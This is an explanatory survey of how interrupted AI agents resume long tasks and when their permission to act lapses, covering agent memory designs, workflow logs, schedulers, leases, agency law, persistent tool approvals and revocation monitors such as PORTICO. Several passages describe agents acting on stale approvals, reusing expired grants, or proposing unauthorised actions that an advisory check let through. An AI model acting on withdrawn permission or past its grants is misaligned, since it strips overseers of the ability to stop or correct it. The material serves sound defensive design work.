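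Even very short interruptions cause errors. In a 2014 study by Altmann, Trafton and David Hambrick, people had to keep their place in a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people went on to the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase, so people still knew how to do each step and had only lost their place. An agent with a complete transcript avoids this problem, but an agent that resumes from a summary may lose its place too.

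Psychologists call remembering to do something later *prospective memory*. It can also fail by leading people to act on an intention that is already finished. In 2012, Michael Scullin, Julie Bugg and Mark McDaniel asked younger and older adults to press the Q key whenever they saw the word "corn" or "dancer", then told them that this task was finished. When the two words later reappeared while participants were deciding whether strings of letters were real words, some people pressed Q again. Older adults did so more often, although the two groups had done about equally well at the original task. A familiar cue can evidently trigger an intention even when people know it is finished.

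### Stores of pending intentions

Most memory systems for language-model agents look backwards. They save notes about the past and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to the present. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, instead store each intention as a record with three fields: a trigger, an action, and a status of pending, done or cancelled. At every step, their agent does the following:

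1. It turns any new request into a record.
2. It updates existing records if somebody has rescheduled, changed or cancelled a task.
3. It filters out records that cannot be due yet, using ordinary program code.
4. It queries any source that a remaining trigger depends on, such as an inbox, and then decides which actions are due.

They tested it on PM-Bench, a simulated week of 80 steps in which an agent goes about everyday activities and has to remember tasks along the way. Some cues appear only if the agent checks a clock or another source. The score, called Set-F1, is

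2H / (2H + F + M),

where *H* is the number of actions the agent took when they were due, *F* the number it took when they were not, and *M* the number of due actions it missed. An agent that does eight of ten due tasks and two that aren't due scores 16/20, or 80%.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark for a design called Pro-Memory, which separates three questions about an intention. An intention is *pending* if the agent still holds it, *ready* if the present situation calls for acting on it, and *issued* once the agent has sent out the action. An intention can be pending without being ready, and the agent may not issue a ready one because it has something else to do.

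Pro-Memory decides whether an intention is ready by comparing the stored evidence for it with the latest observation. It can then act, wait, look up a missing fact, or conclude that the task is already done or has been withdrawn. The latest observation cannot serve as the historical evidence, so a single message can't both create a stored intention and trigger it. If the user never gave a condition for acting, the agent leaves that field empty rather than inventing one.

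| Design | Model | No added memory | Best rival memory system | With the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Wu | DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 58.3% | 82.9% |
| Zhao and Wu | Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 54.4% | 70.1% |
| Zhao and Wu | Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| Zhao and Wu | Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 6.6% | 66.2% |
| Bei and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Bei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
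| Bei and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% |
| Bei and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 72.2% | 70.7% |
| Bei and colleagues | GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% |

The two sets of results don't show which design is better because they come from different models, none of which is among the strongest of late 2026. In Zhao and Wu's tests, DeepSeek-Chat did worse with every backward-looking memory system than with no added memory. Retrieved notes about a task apparently prompted it to act at the wrong time or crowded out information it needed.

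Tasks that had been rescheduled, cancelled or overridden remained difficult. DeepSeek-Chat missed 55.6% of them without the store and 22.2% with it, while Gemma-E2B still missed 77.8% with it. All the reported rates are multiples of one ninth, so this group probably contains only nine tasks, and 22.2% would be two misses.

The lead of Bei and colleagues' agent over its best rival is smaller than it appears in the table. For some models, the agent learned from the evaluator's feedback on earlier simulated days, which its rivals did not receive. In repeated runs on three models, its average lead on PM-Bench was 3.9 percentage points with this feedback and 1.9 without it.

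In other tests, parts of the design were switched off. When the agent discarded its pending intentions at each new event, its score fell by only about two points, presumably because the model could still find the original requests in its context window. It might not be able to find them after a weekend's interruption and a compaction. Cutting the links between intentions and their evidence lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by more, 8.5 points, and more than doubled its false alarms.

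In one case from the benchmark, the agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time, and a later message cancelled the call. Two rival systems proposed the call too early because they had retrieved memories related to it. One of them proposed it again after the cancellation, much like the people who pressed Q for a finished task. Pro-Memory removed the intention and proposed nothing.

### Remembering a task and being allowed to do it

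Pro-Memory succeeded in that case because the cancellation reached it, but the manager's withdrawal on Saturday might not. In Zhao and Wu's store, the Friday deployment would be a record with the trigger "tests passed", the action "deploy version 2.3" and the status "pending". On Monday the agent would look up the test results, see that the tests had passed, and conclude that the deployment was due. It queries only the sources its triggers refer to, and this trigger doesn't refer to the system that records approvals.

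A designer could add the approval to the trigger, so that the agent has to check for it before the task counts as due. This is better than marking the task as cancelled whenever permission is missing. If the approval is withdrawn only temporarily, an agent that deletes the task will have forgotten it when the approval returns, and the customer will go on waiting. An agent that treats the stored task as its permission will deploy without approval.

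Storing the request separately from the permission to act on it avoids both errors. The record that the manager asked for version 2.3 can stay in the store until the task is finished, but before deploying it, the agent has to check for current permission somewhere the manager can change it while the agent is switched off.

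## How do workflow systems resume interrupted work?

Well before language models existed, engineers built *workflow systems* to complete long, multi-step automated jobs despite crashes and restarts. These systems handle a case that the BDI designs left open, in which the machine crashes before the agent can run a suspend method. Designers of language-model agents now use many of the same techniques.

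### Record, replay, continue

The simplest technique is *checkpointing*. A program regularly saves a snapshot of its whole state, and after a crash it loads the latest snapshot and continues from there. If it saves once an hour, a crash will lose half an hour of work on average. The program can safely repeat any calculations from that period, but it may also send payments and emails a second time.

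*Durable execution* keeps a record of every step instead. Suppose the release of version 2.3 is a workflow with four steps: run the tests, pay an outside firm $500 for a security scan, deploy, and email the customer. The system then works as follows:

1. Whenever a step finishes, the system writes its result to a log that will survive a crash.
2. After a crash, the system starts the workflow program again from its first line.
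3. When the program reaches a step that has a result in the log, the system returns that result without performing the step.
4. At the first step with no recorded result, the system performs the step for real, and the workflow continues as normal.

If the machine crashes just before the deployment, Monday's replay reads the test results and the scan report from the log, then deploys. The programmer doesn't have to write special code to handle the crash.

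Replay works only if the program makes the same choices both times. If a program reads the clock and takes one branch on Friday and another on Monday, it will no longer match its log. Programmers therefore put anything that might vary, such as reading the clock or querying a database, in a step whose result is recorded.

This also makes replay risky when facts change. If the workflow checked the list of security flaws at 17:05 on Friday and found none, replay will return "no known flaws" on Monday, even if someone has listed one since. A designer who wants a fresh answer has to add another check directly before the deployment, where the log has no result yet.

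A resumed workflow can also follow outdated company rules. Suppose the company changes the workflow program on Saturday so that every release needs a sign-off from the security team. The new program may not match the old log, so operators often use the old program to finish workflows that have already started. Friday's release would then run on Monday without the sign-off.

### A payment missing from the log

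A workflow system cannot pay a bill and record the payment in the same instant. Suppose the bank pays the $500 and the machine crashes before the system writes the log entry. On Monday, the log shows the finished tests and no payment, just as it would if the crash had come before the payment. If the workflow pays now, the firm may receive $1,000. If it skips the step, the firm may receive nothing. Writing the log entry first doesn't help, because the machine could then crash before making the payment.

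A more capable model could not solve this by thinking harder, as Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, explains. Let *h* be the history in which the bank paid and *h′* the one in which it didn't. Write *O* for what the agent observes and *S* for the set of actions that are safe to take next. The agent has a problem when

O(h) = O(h′) and S(h) ∩ S(h′) = ∅.

The two histories look the same to the agent, and no action is safe in both. A better model may be better at judging which history is more likely, but it can't guarantee the right action. Wang suggests that the tool either make the histories look different, for example by letting the agent look up the payment's status, or make the same action safe in both.

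An *idempotency key* lets a workflow safely resend a payment without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. The workflow creates a unique label for the payment, stores it, and sends it with the request. If the bank receives the same label again, it returns the result of the first request and moves no more money. This makes the payment *idempotent*, meaning that performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once.

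The label has to be available after the crash, because an agent that creates a new one on Monday may pay twice. This is more likely when a language model writes each request from scratch, so it is safer for the harness to derive the label from the task. The bank also has to keep the label for longer than the interruption, since a service that deletes labels after a day can't use them to prevent a duplicate payment after 64 hours.

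Some operations, such as "set the servers to version 2.3", are idempotent without a key but can still be unsafe to repeat later. If a colleague deployed version 2.4 on Sunday, repeating the command on Monday would return the servers to the older version.

A *compensating action* makes up for a step that succeeded but should no longer stand. Like the clean-up methods in BDI agents, it does not erase the earlier step. If the company has paid for the scan and the deployment then fails permanently, the workflow can request a refund. If several steps need compensation, the workflow usually starts with the latest and works backwards. The machine can also crash during a refund, so the refund needs its own idempotency key.

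Some outside services don't accept keys, but an agent may still be able to find out what happened. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a platform for research agents that submit long jobs to outside schedulers. Before submitting a job, the platform records it with a unique identifier, and afterwards it saves a receipt. If it cannot save the receipt, it marks the job as "submitted, needs recovery, do not resubmit". It then uses the identifier to look up the job in the scheduler.

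### The same failure with different tools

Wang measured how much these features help by testing three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) and causing a particular failure during each task. Each pair of runs used the same model, task, starting state and failure, and differed only in the tools' features.

| What the better tools offered | Failure | Pairs | Change with the better tools |
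|---|---|---|---|
| A way to continue an existing call | The call was interrupted | 72 | Recovery up 100 percentage points |
| A record of the call outside the running process | The process lost its own state | 72 | Recovery up 100 points |
| Information on effects, such as whether a retry repeats them | The action took effect but the reply was lost | 72 | Duplicate effects down 56.9 points |
| Stronger safeguards on effects, such as preconditions | Data went out of date or permission changed | 72 | Unsafe actions down 50.0 points |
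| A way to check the result | The tool reported the wrong outcome | 144 | False final reports down 27.8 points |

In every pair in the first two rows, the agent recovered with the feature but not without it. Wang tested each feature on failures it was meant to fix, which makes these results less surprising. They don't show how often agents encounter such failures in practice.

A lost connection and a dead process need different remedies. An agent that loses its connection during a call needs a way to continue that call. An agent whose process has died, as in a weekend restart, also needs a record outside that process that the call exists.

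The fourth row is the most relevant to stale commitments because here the agent sometimes had to stop. Wang counted a safe refusal as correct when the task's rules required one. For example, an agent told to update a record only if nobody had changed it would succeed by leaving a changed record alone.

### Jobs missed while the machine was off

Logs help with jobs that had already started, but a scheduler also needs a rule for jobs that should have started while it was off. It can run every missed job, run one to catch up, skip them all, or start a late job only before a deadline. An hourly job would miss about 64 runs during the weekend's interruption.

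When the scheduler in Quartz, a widely used scheduling library, starts, it searches for stored triggers that missed their time and handles each according to that trigger's own instruction (*Lesson 4*). *Enum CronTriggerMisfireInstruction* lists the available instructions for calendar-based triggers in the .NET version. Apache Airflow's *Dag Runs* gives the rules for a system that schedules data processing, and Kubernetes' *CronJob* gives the rules for a system that runs programs across many machines. The manual for systemd, which manages background services on Linux computers, treats sleep differently from power-off.

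| Scheduler | Default after missed runs | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz.NET, calendar-based trigger | Run once, then return to the schedule | Run every missed job, or skip them |
| Airflow | Run only the latest period | Run every missed period |
| Kubernetes | Start late, with no deadline | Skip after a deadline |
| systemd, after sleep | Run once | Wake the computer when the job is due |
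| systemd, after power-off | Skip | Run once |

The best rule for handling missed runs depends on the job. Nurkiewicz considers a job that deletes temporary files every minute in *Quartz scheduler misfire instructions explained*. After a 20-minute delay, one run does as much good as 20. A job that fetches stock prices at a quarter past each hour should skip a run that is even five minutes late, because a gap in the data is better than a wrong price.

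Running every missed job makes sense when each has its own data to process. An Airflow run covers a fixed period, so the run for 1 January processes that day's data no matter when it starts. In an example from Airflow's documentation, a daily workflow has a start date of 1 December 2015, but the scheduler first picks it up on the morning of 2 January 2016. By default, the scheduler creates one run, for 1 January. With catch-up switched on, it creates a run for each of the 32 completed days. The documentation recommends leaving catch-up off if the program processes data up to the present instead of keeping to its assigned period.

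Defaults for handling missed runs can surprise people who rely on them. Apache Airflow used to run every missed period unless someone switched catch-up off. That default has changed, so the same outage could have a different result after an upgrade. In an older example from Quartz, a trigger that repeats every few seconds waits for its next normal time after a missed run, whereas a calendar-based one runs immediately. Under systemd, a computer that was asleep when a job was due runs it on waking, but one that was switched off skips it unless someone has changed the setting.

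Restarts can prevent a job from ever running. The systemd manual describes laptops that make weekly backups, each after a random delay of up to five days so that they don't all start at once. If a laptop gets a four-day delay but restarts more often than every four days, the delay starts over each time and the backup never runs. A newer setting fixes this by giving each laptop a permanent offset from the scheduled time.

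Of these rules, only the deadline stops a job from running because it is late. The Kubernetes documentation gives the example of a backup that runs twice a day and may start up to eight hours late, after which it is better to wait for the next one. Kubernetes counts a job that misses its deadline as failed, so there is a record of it. If no deadline is set and a job has missed more than 100 runs, Kubernetes logs an error instead of starting a catch-up run. Over the weekend, a half-hourly job would miss 128 runs and exceed that limit, but an hourly job would not. The error message includes advice to check for a faulty clock, so the limit is probably meant to catch malfunctions, not stale tasks.

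A deadline is a rough substitute for checking whether anyone still wants the job. Suppose the company scheduled the release for 18:00 on Friday with a four-hour deadline. If the machine came back online at 20:00, the scheduler would start the release even if the manager had withdrawn approval at 19:00. The scheduler would skip the release if the machine came back online on Monday, even if everyone still wanted it.

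Kubernetes also lets people suspend a schedule, and runs that come due during the suspension count as missed. According to its documentation, if there is no deadline for starting them, missed jobs start immediately when someone lifts the suspension. A manager who suspended the schedule on Friday to stop one release, then lifted the suspension on Monday to allow the next, could therefore trigger the release they meant to stop.

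### When a saved plan goes stale

Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and other infrastructure, uses a stricter test than a deadline. It compares the setup a company wants with its record of what exists, and lists the changes needed. An engineer can save this list as a plan, have a colleague review it, and apply it later. The record has a serial number that goes up when the record changes. If the record has changed since the plan was made, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. The engineer then has to make a new plan, which may need another review because its changes may differ.

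Terraform uses a *version check*, which tests whether a record has changed at all since someone read it. The check is quick and doesn't require anyone to judge which changes matter, so it also rejects plans that are still good. For example, Terraform rejects a plan if a colleague has changed the label on an unrelated server in the same record. A *condition check*, which tests whether the particular facts that justify an action still hold, would accept the plan, but somebody would first have to list those facts.

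A version check also misses anything that doesn't alter the record. If someone changes a server on Saturday without using Terraform, the serial number stays the same and the saved plan still passes on Monday. It would also pass if someone had found a security flaw in version 2.3 or the manager had withdrawn approval by telling a colleague.

### Workers that return too late

If several machines can do the same job, an interrupted machine may resume after another has taken over. Systems often prevent two machines from working on a job at once by giving one of them a *lease*, a lock that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. If the holder crashes, the lease expires and another machine can take over.

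Suppose worker A takes a ten-minute lease on the deployment at 17:00 on Friday and freezes at 17:05, just before sending the command to deploy version 2.3. The lease expires, worker B takes over, and by Sunday B has deployed version 2.4. On Monday, A continues from where it stopped. It had checked its lease just before freezing, so it sends the old command without checking again. A second check would make this less likely, but A could still freeze between that check and the command.

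The servers receiving the command therefore have to check it. Each new lease comes with a higher number, called a *fencing token*, which the worker attaches to every command it sends. The servers store the highest number they have received and reject any command with a lower one. If A's token is 33 and B's is 34, the servers reject A's command once they have received one from B.

A fencing token doesn't show that anyone still wants the task. If no other worker took over during the weekend, 33 is still the highest number and the servers accept A's command, even if the manager has withdrawn approval.

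*Research-Native by Construction* separates who owns a project from what the owner is doing, which a lease can conflate. In its platform, a lock file shows who owns the project, while a regularly renewed signal shows whether the owner is working, parked, waiting for a person or idle. The platform can also report the activity as unknown when it can't be determined. A system that combined ownership and activity might report a dead worker as still running, so nobody would take over its task.

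*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea much like fencing tokens to the servers that run language models, for cases where an agent replaces a plan while the model is still working on it. Suppose a coding agent has started redesigning a program's interface when the user tells it to change only the program's internals. The agent's software cancels the old request, but text from it may already be waiting for delivery. In 18 tests of ordinary cancellation, applications still received a total of 170 obsolete tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces).

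In their system, each plan has a version number that rises when the agent's software replaces the plan. Each piece of output also has a number, and the server blocks output that is out of date. The server blocks the old plan before letting the new one reuse computation that is still valid, such as the model's processing of files that both plans need. With this system, the same tests produced no obsolete output.

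The difference was larger when changes of plan came close together. Zhang and his co-authors replayed the timing of 24 recorded interruptions to coding agents over two minutes. With ordinary cancellation, applications received 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final plans made progress. With version numbers, they received none, and all nine plans made progress.

The agent's software has to notify the server when a new plan replaces an old one, because the server doesn't determine when a plan is out of date. The software also remains responsible for actions in outside systems. A paused plan keeps its version number and authority however long the pause lasts, so if nobody replaces Friday's plan over the weekend, the server still treats its output as current on Monday.

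### How language-model agents resume

Most language-model agents resume from saved messages, which are less exact than a workflow log. When ResearchGym (Garikaparthi et al.) restores a transcript, it removes a final tool call that has no result so that the call doesn't confuse the model. The agent then receives an instruction to continue and proceeds "as if no interruption occurred".

This is reasonable for experiments in an isolated container, where nobody else is likely to change the files while the agent is off. It would be dangerous for a deployment or a payment, because an unfinished call may have taken effect, and removing it deletes the agent's only record of the attempt. An agent that crashed while paying the $500 would read on Monday that it had been about to pay, and would probably pay again.

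Garikaparthi and his co-authors also had trouble with the resumption features of existing coding agents. Claude Code's resume feature did not work reliably for them at the time, so they pasted up to 140,000 characters of the old transcript into a new session. After repeated failures, OpenAI's Codex sometimes started an empty conversation without reporting an error. An agent in that position has no record of its commitments, so it abandons them without deciding to. The researchers' software checked for a new conversation identifier, stopped Codex when one appeared, and reopened the original conversation.

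Wang notes that the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has an extension that gives a long task a lasting handle. After an interruption, an agent can use the handle to check the task's status, update the task or cancel it. But Wang points out that the protocol leaves the tool's developer to decide whether a change is safe to repeat and whether the tool should reject a change based on old data.

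*Research-Native by Construction* describes a platform that resumes a run by restoring the messages and the record of tool calls. It recomputes the agent's instructions, the tools it may use and the requirements its work must meet, so the resumed run follows the rules in force at that point. If the company had added the security sign-off on Saturday, an agent built this way would need it on Monday, unlike a workflow that finishes on its old program.

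This can leave an agent with half-finished work that no longer meets the requirements, but that is probably better than finishing it under rules the company has dropped. The paper doesn't compare the platform with others, so it is unclear how well resumed agents adapt. The method also applies only to rules the platform stores. The manager's approval on Friday was a message, so the platform would restore it with the rest of the conversation, and the agent would read it on Monday as if it were still valid.

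A release workflow could therefore use nearly all of these mechanisms and still deploy version 2.3 against the manager's wishes. The log would record that the tests had passed, the idempotency key would prevent a second payment, and the agent could use the fencing token to confirm that no other worker had taken over. The agent would know what it had done and what came next, but the manager's withdrawal would stop it only if somebody had built in a check for it.

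## When does permission to act lapse?

A resumed agent can tell from a workflow log where it stopped, but not whether it still has permission to continue. This problem is much older than software. Company representatives, banks and doctors all act on permission they were given earlier, and each field has its own rules about when that permission lapses.

### Authority in agency law

In US law, an *agent* is a person who acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarises the rules, which US courts often follow. These rules apply to people and organisations, not programs. To see how they work, suppose the release manager had left Friday's deployment to a human deputy, who then spent the weekend without a phone.

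The deputy has *actual authority* if, at the time of deploying, they reasonably believe that the manager wants them to, judging by what the manager has communicated. Friday's approval is good evidence of authority on Monday, but it doesn't settle the matter. Authority can end in several ways:

- The manager and the deputy may have agreed on when it would end.
- The manager can revoke it at any time, even after agreeing not to. The revocation takes effect once the deputy has notice of it.
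- It ends if circumstances change so that the deputy should reasonably conclude that the manager would no longer agree.
- If the manager dies, it ends once the deputy has notice of the death.

If the manager withdrew approval on Saturday and the deputy has no notice of it, the deputy still has authority on Monday, as long as it is reasonable for them to believe they do. It would be hard to argue that this belief was reasonable if the deputy returned after 64 hours and deployed without reading their messages.

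Under the rule about changed circumstances, authority can end without anyone withdrawing it. A deputy who reads on Monday that version 2.3 has a serious security flaw should probably conclude that the manager would no longer agree to its release. The deputy's authority would then be gone, even though the company's system would still show the approval. The same applies if the customer has cancelled and the deputy knows that the manager wanted the release only for that customer.

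An agent may still have *apparent authority* after the principal revokes its actual authority. Apparent authority exists if a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. Suppose the company had led the outside security firm to believe that the deputy could order scans. The manager then tells the deputy to stop, but nobody tells the firm. If the deputy orders another $500 scan, the deputy has breached a duty to the company, but the company probably still has to pay. To avoid this liability, a principal who withdraws permission needs to tell the people who rely on it as well as the agent.

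### Old cheques and old consent

Banks have a rule based on time alone. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted with small variations, a bank doesn't have to pay an ordinary cheque more than six months after its date, but it may still pay in good faith and charge the customer's account. According to the official comment printed with the D.C. Code's *Bank not obliged to pay check more than 6 months old*, banks regard such a cheque as stale and normally consult the customer before paying it. The rule lets them pay because they sometimes know the customer wants them to, as with a company's dividend cheques.

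After six months, the bank can choose whether to pay, but the customer's instruction isn't void. An agent could treat an old approval similarly. Past a certain age, the approval would no longer oblige the agent to deploy, but the agent could still do so if it had good reason to think the manager wanted it.

According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 4-405*, a bank keeps its authority to pay after a customer dies until it knows of the death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act. Even a bank that knows may go on paying the customer's cheques for ten days after the death.

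Doctors in the UK have to look again however recent the decision is. The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the body that regulates them, tells doctors to review a patient's decision immediately before treatment. This is particularly important in six situations:

- A colleague had the original discussion with the patient.
- Significant time has passed.
- The patient's condition has changed.
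- The doctor has reason to think the patient has changed their mind.
- Some part of the treatment has changed.
- New information about benefits or risks might lead the patient to choose differently.

The guidance doesn't specify how much time is significant. In a 2014 case under earlier guidance, MDDUS, which advises UK doctors, judged that a consent form signed almost two years earlier was too old to be valid, though it noted that there was no official time limit.

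Medicine probably has the strictest of these rules because treatment is often irreversible and the patient is usually there to ask. The Friday deployment may be hard to reverse too, but the manager might not be available at 09:00 on Monday.

Software has an equivalent for each trigger in these rules. Permission can also lapse because its purpose is complete. Software uses this trigger more than the law, which mostly treats it as one kind of changed circumstance.

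| Trigger | Example outside computing | Equivalent in software | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time passes | A cheque turns six months old | A credential expires | A withdrawal before the expiry date |
| Facts change | A patient's condition changes | The agent checks the relevant facts before acting | Facts that nobody thought to list |
| The purpose is complete | A deputy finds that a colleague has done the job | Permission ends with a subtask | A purpose that nobody needs any more but nobody completed |
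| Someone withdraws permission | A principal revokes an agent's authority | An administrator revokes a credential | Work that the agent has already passed on |

### What a valid credential shows

An *access token* is a credential, like a password, that a service issues to a program for a limited time. Expiry limits the damage when someone withdraws permission but the service isn't notified. If a token lasts *L* hours and the withdrawal is equally likely to come at any point in that time, the token stays usable for an average of *L*/2 hours afterwards, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 15 days for a 30-day token. If the service is notified, revoking the token can stop its use much sooner.

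The limit disappears if the agent can renew its own tokens. Many services let a program exchange a longer-lived credential for a new access token without anyone's approval. On Monday, the agent could get a new token and use it to act on an approval that is 64 hours old. The deployment server would accept the token because it shows that this agent may deploy to these machines, even if the manager no longer wants version 2.3 there, the version is unsafe, or no customer is waiting for it.

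An administrator could fix this by giving the agent a credential that works only for deploying version 2.3 and only until Friday evening. But that credential would also stop the agent from deploying on Monday, even if everyone still wanted the release.

### How long "always allow" lasts

Coding agents ask their users before running many commands, and most offer an option not to ask again. The table shows the longest-lasting option described in each source, which include documentation from Anthropic and GitHub, OpenAI's *Rules*, VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*, Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* and GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*. A repository stores a project's code and its history.

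| Tool | How long the approval lasts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | All future sessions, for shell commands | The same repository |
| Codex | All future runs, for commands | All of the user's projects |
| Copilot CLI | All future sessions | The same repository or directory, or everywhere for web domains |
| VS Code | All future sessions | Everywhere |
| Gemini CLI | All future sessions | The current permission mode and more permissive ones |
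| GitLab Duo | Until the session ends | The current session |

GitLab has paused work on making approvals last longer. The other tools also have shorter options. In Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, and OpenAI lets Codex users approve a type of action for one session only. If a user of GitHub's Copilot CLI approves a tool for the running session and later resumes that session, Copilot asks for approval again.

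Stored approvals could also expire by date, but Codex's rules have no field for an expiry date. In the little-known Ninja CLI, according to its *Approvals & safety*, an approval lasts about 30 minutes if the user grants it for a session and about 30 days if they grant it for a project.

A permanent approval is reasonable for a command that runs tests, since the risk of running them changes little over time. It is riskier for deployment because the approval covers a kind of command, while the manager was deciding about one release. When a Claude Code user approves "npm test" and chooses not to be asked again, the saved rule also matches longer commands that begin with those words. Months later, a similar rule for a deployment command could allow the release of version 2.4, although the manager considered only version 2.3.

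To withdraw such an approval, the manager has to tell the agent and also either remove the saved rule or add one that forbids the command. The new rule would take precedence over the saved approval. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. If the manager only types "don't deploy 2.3" into the conversation on Saturday, the saved rule still permits the command.

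### Permission that ends with a subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase to mean temporary permission that an agent can still use after the reason for it has gone. The paper proposes a monitor called PORTICO, which sits between a coding agent and its tools. Before the task starts, someone writes a *task contract* that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what is forbidden, and which events end a temporary permission.

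In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one program file and carry it through to a second:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its tests and the command that runs them.
2. It requests the second file, which the contract lists as available on request. PORTICO issues a *handle*, a temporary code that works only for that file and for this one grant.
3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
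4. The tests pass, so PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's options.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

The agent may remember the second file's name, but it can't open the file without a new grant. A grant ends only on a trusted event, such as a test run that PORTICO itself started or a withdrawal by an authenticated person. The model's own statements, such as that a subtask is complete, neither end nor extend a grant.

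Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. PORTICO refused every time in ten runs where the agent tried to reread a file after its grant had ended, and it blocked all six scripted attempts to write with an old handle. The other version allowed every reread and carried out every write. The two versions differed in the same way when a language model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, was instructed to reuse an old permission. These tests confirm that cancelling handles works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents would misuse old permissions on their own.

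Cancelling permissions also stopped some legitimate work. In 42 runs on real software projects, agents finished the task in 31 with PORTICO and in all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some grants ended too early with no trusted way to reopen them, and some models failed to ask for a new grant. On a larger set of test tasks, many of which needed extra access partway through, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. When agents could not request extra access, they succeeded in 21% of runs.

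PORTICO will also allow too much if the contract grants too much. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write. PORTICO controls only the actions that go through it. An action already under way when a grant ends needs another check just before it takes effect.

If the manager withdrew approval for the Friday deployment through an authenticated control, the agent would lose its permission before it could act on Monday, because PORTICO applies any waiting withdrawals before it considers the agent's next request. If the manager only told a colleague, the grant would still be open, because a weekend with the machine off doesn't complete a subtask. A designer could close the grant by treating every interruption as the end of a phase. The agent would then need a new trusted event, such as a fresh approval, to reopen it.

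### Revoking work that the agent has passed on

Revoking an agent's permissions may not stop work it has already handed over. Suppose an agent queues a deployment with a hosting company on Friday, to run on Sunday night, and the agent's machine then restarts. On Saturday, the manager cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its program isn't running. The deployment can still go ahead on Sunday if the queue doesn't check the token again.

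Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of the manager's three steps is enough. A service that acknowledges a cancellation may have accepted only the request to cancel. A stopped program shows only that one program has stopped. Revoking a token blocks that token, but perhaps not other credentials that the agent obtained with it or jobs that a service has already accepted. They propose a fuller procedure:

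1. The system permanently records that the approval has ended, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Every service that could carry out an action under the approval installs a *fence*, which rejects any such action from then on.
3. The system accounts for every outstanding job, message and credential. Each must have ended, have taken effect before the fence went up, or have moved to another approval that is sufficient by itself.
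4. The system certifies that the approval can cause no further actions only if nothing is missing. If it finds work that could still go ahead, it reports that. If a service can't supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", however long the system has waited.

The fencing tokens that workflow systems use reject an old worker only after another has taken over. Zhu and Wang's fence rejects an action once its approval has ended, even if no other worker has taken over.

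Moving work to another approval keeps the procedure from stopping work that is still approved. For example, two managers might each approve a release that the same deployment worker carries out. If one manager withdraws approval, shutting down the worker would also stop the other manager's release. The worker may continue, but only with tasks that the other manager's approval covers.

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 simulated cases. A late action went ahead in both cases where the cancellation had only been acknowledged, and in the one case where the system had recorded the end of the approval but had not installed a fence. With the fence in place, the system rejected the late action in both cases tested, and again after a restart and when an outdated process tried to act. All 17 cases ended as expected, but none involved a real outside service.

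The procedure works only if every service involved cooperates. A service that offers no fence, reliable status report, expiry or final receipt could leave the result indeterminate forever. The procedure also doesn't undo anything that took effect before the fence was in place.

### Keeping track of who granted what

Revocation can also go wrong if nobody recorded where a permission came from. Suppose the release manager leaves the company on Saturday and the company revokes everything the manager had granted. The agent's permission to deploy, which came from the manager, ends unless the head of engineering had also granted it directly. A list of the permissions in force on Friday would look the same either way.

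Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, prove that such lists can hide a great many differences. Suppose *N* people or programs can receive a permission from its owner and pass it on to one another. There are then at least

2^(N(N − 1)/2)

sets of grants that look identical if one sees only who can pass permission to whom, directly or through others, but that require different decisions after some future revocation. With ten people or programs, that is 2^45, so a system that always decides correctly needs at least 45 yes-or-no facts that such a list leaves out.

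Choi and colleagues then tested language models on pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. GPT-5.6 answered both cases correctly in 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history, and in none when given a short summary. The two summaries in each pair were identical, so no model could have reliably told the cases apart. An agent that resumes from a compacted note such as "Deploy 2.3 after tests (approved)" has the same problem if someone's authority to approve has since ended.

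Keeping the records outside the model helps if a program enforces them. In one run, the authorisation check was only advisory, and a Qwen model proposed eight unauthorised actions, all of which went ahead. In a separate run, a program first checked each action against a trusted record. The model still proposed eight unauthorised actions, but the program blocked them all.

### What remains when permission ends

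In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) propose that revoking an agent's permission stops any new use of it, but doesn't erase a purchase or promise that someone has already accepted, and doesn't settle a remote action whose outcome is unknown. They add that a cancelled job may end without counting as fulfilled, and that fulfilment requires someone to have met or validly transferred the obligations involved. They illustrate these rules with invented cases and have not yet tested them in practice.

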